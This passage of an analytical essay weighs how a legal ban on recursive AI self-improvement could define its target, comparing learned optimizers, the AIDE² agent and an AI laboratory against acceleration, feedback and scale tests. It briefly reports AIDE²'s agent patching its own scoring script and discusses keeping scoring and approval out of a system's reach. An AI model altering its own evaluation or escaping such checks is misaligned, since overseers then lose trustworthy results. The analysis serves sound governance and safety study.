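| Language model learning in context | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| AIDE² | Only in the ignition test | Only in the ignition test | No | Not shown | Only through its language models |
| Laboratory whose models do much of the research | No | Yes | Depends on whether people count as part of the system | Yes, once the speed-up is large enough to measure | Yes |

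### A small network and a large laboratory

The matrix that Irie and colleagues designed is self-referential by construction, but it has only run in small networks, and in the game tests its changes to itself lasted no longer than one episode.

AI development at Anthropic does not have this self-referential structure. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) summarizes a report that the company published in June 2026. It reports that AI models write 80% of Anthropic's code and that a typical engineer there produces eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. None of this requires a model to edit its own weights. People choose a direction, a model writes code that helps to train a new model, and the new model then takes over the writing. This loop runs through the whole organization, and each part of it looks like an ordinary tool. A ban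 that defined self-improvement as literal self-reference would therefore cover a small network playing Bigfish but not Anthropic's development process.

The definition would also be easy to avoid. A language model that learns in context falls outside it, even though a network with fixed weights and a memory can reproduce anything the matrix does.

AIDE² mostly escapes too, because in its main run a fixed, human-built agent proposed the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues still call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. Lu and colleagues use the same term for RSI-Opt, though they state that it never modifies how the meta-agent makes improvements. If a statute used the term without defining it, a court would have to choose between these usages and stricter ones.

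### Improving a procedure and improving the improver

A definition could instead be based on whether a product improves the process that made it. This would cover the laboratory, but also far too much else. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a definition this loose could apply to almost any technology in human history. Self-hosting compilers fit it, as do computers that help engineers design the next generation of chips.

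Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) draw a finer distinction in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, using the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. Someone can improve the robot's behaviour by showing it a corrected grasp. The robot's learning procedure can also change, for instance the rule that decides which failed grasps need correcting. Whatever revises that rule is the improver, which may be a person, a fixed search or a learned component. They call self-improvement recursive only if the improver gets better and then uses that gain to improve itself again.

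The paper sets two tests for an improver that has learned from earlier repairs. First, it must produce better procedures for new failures than its earlier version does. Second, it must revise itself, and the revised version must beat both the version it started from and a revision made without what it had learned.

Suppose robots trained with the original improver's procedures succeed on 60% of new failures, and their success rate rises to 70% once the improver has learned from past repairs. The system passes the first test. The improver then revises itself and the success rate reaches 78%, compared with 72% for a revision made without the acquired knowledge, so the system also passes the second test. If both revisions had reached 78%, the acquired knowledge would have contributed nothing to the revision, and the system would have failed the second test. Luo and colleagues found no study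 of physical robots that isolates a gain from recursion in this way.

These tests sort the six cases more sensibly than the looser definition. When a person tunes Adam, the person is the improver and the procedure is what improves. Luo and colleagues put ordinary learned optimizers at the same level as this, because the outer training that produces them stays as its designers set it. The 2021 population goes further, since its optimizers also carry out the outer training, but Metz and colleagues ran no comparison that could show it passing either test. In AIDE²'s main run, the improver did not change.

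A regulator, though, could not use these tests to decide whether to allow a system to be built, because they require controlled experiments on a system that already exists. The second test also has no standard design when the improver's knowledge is in its weights, as it would be if a laboratory trained its models on their own research.

The laboratory might fail both tests while its research accelerated. Luo and colleagues don't count the growing expertise of an outside designer as recursion, and much of a laboratory's progress may consist of models making its people more effective. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, instead treats the models, researchers, computers and evaluation procedures as one system. A definition that requires a system to improve "autonomously" is narrower and could miss a laboratory where people still approve every step.

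### How much people keep fixed

The size of the fixed layer is a poor guide to danger. Kirsch and Schmidhuber shrank it about as far as anyone has, and their networks learned only simple tasks such as balancing a pole. AIDE² had a much larger fixed layer and produced an agent that could improve a weather model.

Luo and colleagues explicitly reject this criterion. They look at which component changes in response to earlier revisions, whether or not some outer recipe stays the same. An improver can still pass their first test if a fixed recipe trains it on its own past repairs. A developer could also get round such a rule by leaving one unimportant part fixed.

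If the laboratory's people count as part of the system, the system can change almost anything about itself, including its goals and tests. Otherwise, the people are the fixed layer.

The fixed layer is more useful as a safety requirement. A law could require that the scoring, the test data and the power to approve changes stay out of a system's reach, however the system works. AIDE²'s patch to a scoring script would have broken that rule, even though it fixed a fault. Its developers could have complied and still continued the search by moving the script somewhere the agents could not affect it.

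### Thresholds based on acceleration

Measured acceleration fits the ban's purpose best. A definition based on it would exempt all the small cases and cover the laboratory whether or not people remain involved. Like Anthropic's own threshold, the ban's could require AI to have doubled the speed of progress and sustained that speed.

But a doubling is measured against how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. The regulator would also have to wait to see whether the doubling was sustained. If that takes a year of data, a laboratory working at double speed will have made two years' progress by the time the regulator acts.

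The figures available now come mostly from the companies. They measure different things, none of which is the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's eightfold increase is in the amount of code. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff, when surveyed, estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An index such as Anthropic's, which tracks how much research a company's own model leads, measures who does the work.

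Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in researchers or chips. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. It is also separate from automation, since AI could do all the research and still slow down as ideas became harder to find. Their condition is

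return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing a given level of capability requires. The return to research compares growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. The estimated effect of efficiency on the index is 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive.

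Over one year, research effort has had to triple for efficiency to triple. If laboratories stopped adding people and chips, the 7 points that models gained in that year would have to supply the same growth. If each point made research 15% more productive, productivity would nearly triple and the pace would hold, but at 9% a point it would not quite double and progress would slow.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear speed-up then, and for the later figure they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported more recently. Growth of 9% a point over 16 points produces that fourfold gain, while growth at the 15% threshold would have produced a ninefold one. They think the staff's figure is very likely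 too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that estimate and the same growth in effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below the 9%. Treating the eightfold increase in code as research productivity would give 14%, although that increase covers a somewhat longer period and more code isn't the same as more research. The 9% is also an average, which could hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the latest rate would be 19% a point. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, say that the effect is probably growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

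Better estimates need data that only the companies hold. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public figures for what laboratories spend on running models for research. A legal threshold would need compulsory disclosure and outside auditors, because a company would have good reason to report a low number if it expected a finding of acceleration to halt its work.

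### Speed without feedback, and feedback without speed

Burtsev shows why even accurate measurements of speed could mislead. His model has a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and development and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

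The formula does not include the overall speed of research, so a laboratory that buys more chips can progress quickly with R below 1 and meet a twofold threshold without any self-amplifying feedback. Another laboratory can have R above 1 while its progress still looks ordinary. If R is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months, a small gain can grow by at most 20% per cycle, so it needs almost two years to double, during which a regulator watching benchmark scores might notice nothing.

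Testing one company at a time can also miss gains that amplify across companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each unit of improvement at one adds 0.7 units to its own next system and 0.4 to the other's. Neither company would amplify its gains alone, but if both improve by one unit, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next cycle. Gains spread between companies through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs.

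### Scale and generality

A rule based on scale or generality is the easiest to enforce, and it covers the laboratory. It also covers large models that play no part in research, and tuned Adam when it trains a large enough model. So the rule limits powerful AI and does not need a definition of self-improvement.

Limiting scale may still restrain self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements in algorithms help mainly in large training runs. In an extreme version, capability equals computing power times the smaller of computing power and algorithm quality. With 100 units of computing power, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more computing power. If reality is anything like this, a cap on training also limits how much automated research can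 achieve. It would do less to limit gains like AIDE²'s, which required no training.

Drafters could combine two properties and restrict the use of large, general models to develop their successors. This rule would cover the laboratory but not the 2021 population, the matrix, tuned Adam or ordinary learning in context. It would cover AIDE² if improving an agent's code counted as developing a successor. Read literally, the rule would also forbid an engineer from asking a model to fix one bug in training code, so it would need to specify how much help, or what kind, is restricted. That would bring back some of the measurement problem, although auditors can check what a model worked on more easily than how much it sped up research.

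### Whether to cover the small cases

One argument for covering the small systems is that a rule is easier to keep before there is much to gain by breaking it. Almost nobody would lose anything today by giving up learned optimizers that train themselves. In its report, as quoted by Goldstein, Anthropic says that with frontier AI the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic adds that past arms-control regimes took decades to build.

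In their 2021 paper, Metz and colleagues predicted that feedback loops in which an optimizer improves itself would be "important and powerful" in the future of machine learning, and would bring faster progress than hand-designed methods. By late 2022, after VeLO had trouble training its successor, the group was much more cautious. The prediction is a reason to watch this research, but on its own it's weak evidence for banning it.

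One argument against covering learned optimizers is that the work is easy to hide. According to Anthropic's report, training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. The 2021 experiment occupied 500,000 processor cores for ten days, but 16 H100 chips, which MIRI's drafts would leave unmonitored, could do the estimated amount of computing in about a month. A ban would therefore mostly bind researchers who publish, and outsiders rely on their papers to learn whether the method works. The work is also useful, since a better optimizer makes training cheaper for everyone. Finally, Luo and colleagues put automated searches for network designs and training settings at the same level as learned optimizers, so a broad ban on improving learning procedures would cover those too.

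Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, warns that regulation aimed at unlikely dangers wastes effort, inhibits innovation and can distract from likelier ones. He argues that self-improvement is one of the less likely dangers, because a capable AI would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor. It would rather not build one unless it could be sure the successor shared its goals. This argument concerns an AI that decides for itself whether to self-improve. In all six cases here, people start the process, and neither a learned optimizer nor the matrix can foresee a threat from its successor. Salib's general warning about badly aimed rules still applies to these cases.

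Opponents of covering the small cases often argue that the gains so far are modest. For existing learned optimizers this is a good argument, since the task and the model limit what faster training can achieve. The estimates of Cunningham and colleagues show roughly how much feedback would add. If an optimizer made frontier training 5% more efficient, which none has clearly done, it would add about 0.3 points to the capabilities index. Each point makes research 9% more productive, so the gain in research productivity would be nearly 3%. Each round of feedback would add a little over half as much as the one before, and the 5% would eventually become about 11%.

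But the argument holds only if the feedback stays as weak as it is now. If each round added slightly more than the last, the same 5% gain would keep growing, but the first few rounds would look almost the same as they do with weak feedback. The size of a gain is therefore weak evidence about whether it will compound. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much each generation helps the next, which nobody has done for learned optimizers.

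Supporters of a broad ban can make the opposite mistake of treating any feedback as the start of runaway growth. The models of Burtsev and of Cunningham and colleagues show that an intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow once machines can design better machines, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one. Reducing that part to a tenth of its computing lowers the total from 100 units to 55, and reducing it to zero still leaves 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited burst a growth spurt.

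Burtsev's feedback can also stop by itself. In his example, progress gets harder as a research approach nears its limit, so σ rises from 2 at the start to 4 halfway to the limit. If χ × a stays at 3, R starts at 1.5, falls to 1 a third of the way to the limit and is 0.75 at the halfway point. A new approach could raise the limit and start another burst.

A temporary burst could still do great damage if it compressed several years of progress into a few months. Cunningham and colleagues note that laws and institutions might lag behind, and that people would have less time to put safeguards in place. They also describe a loop that needs no self-improving algorithm, in which better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips produce better AI. A ban on self-improvement would not stop this loop, however carefully its drafters defined the term.
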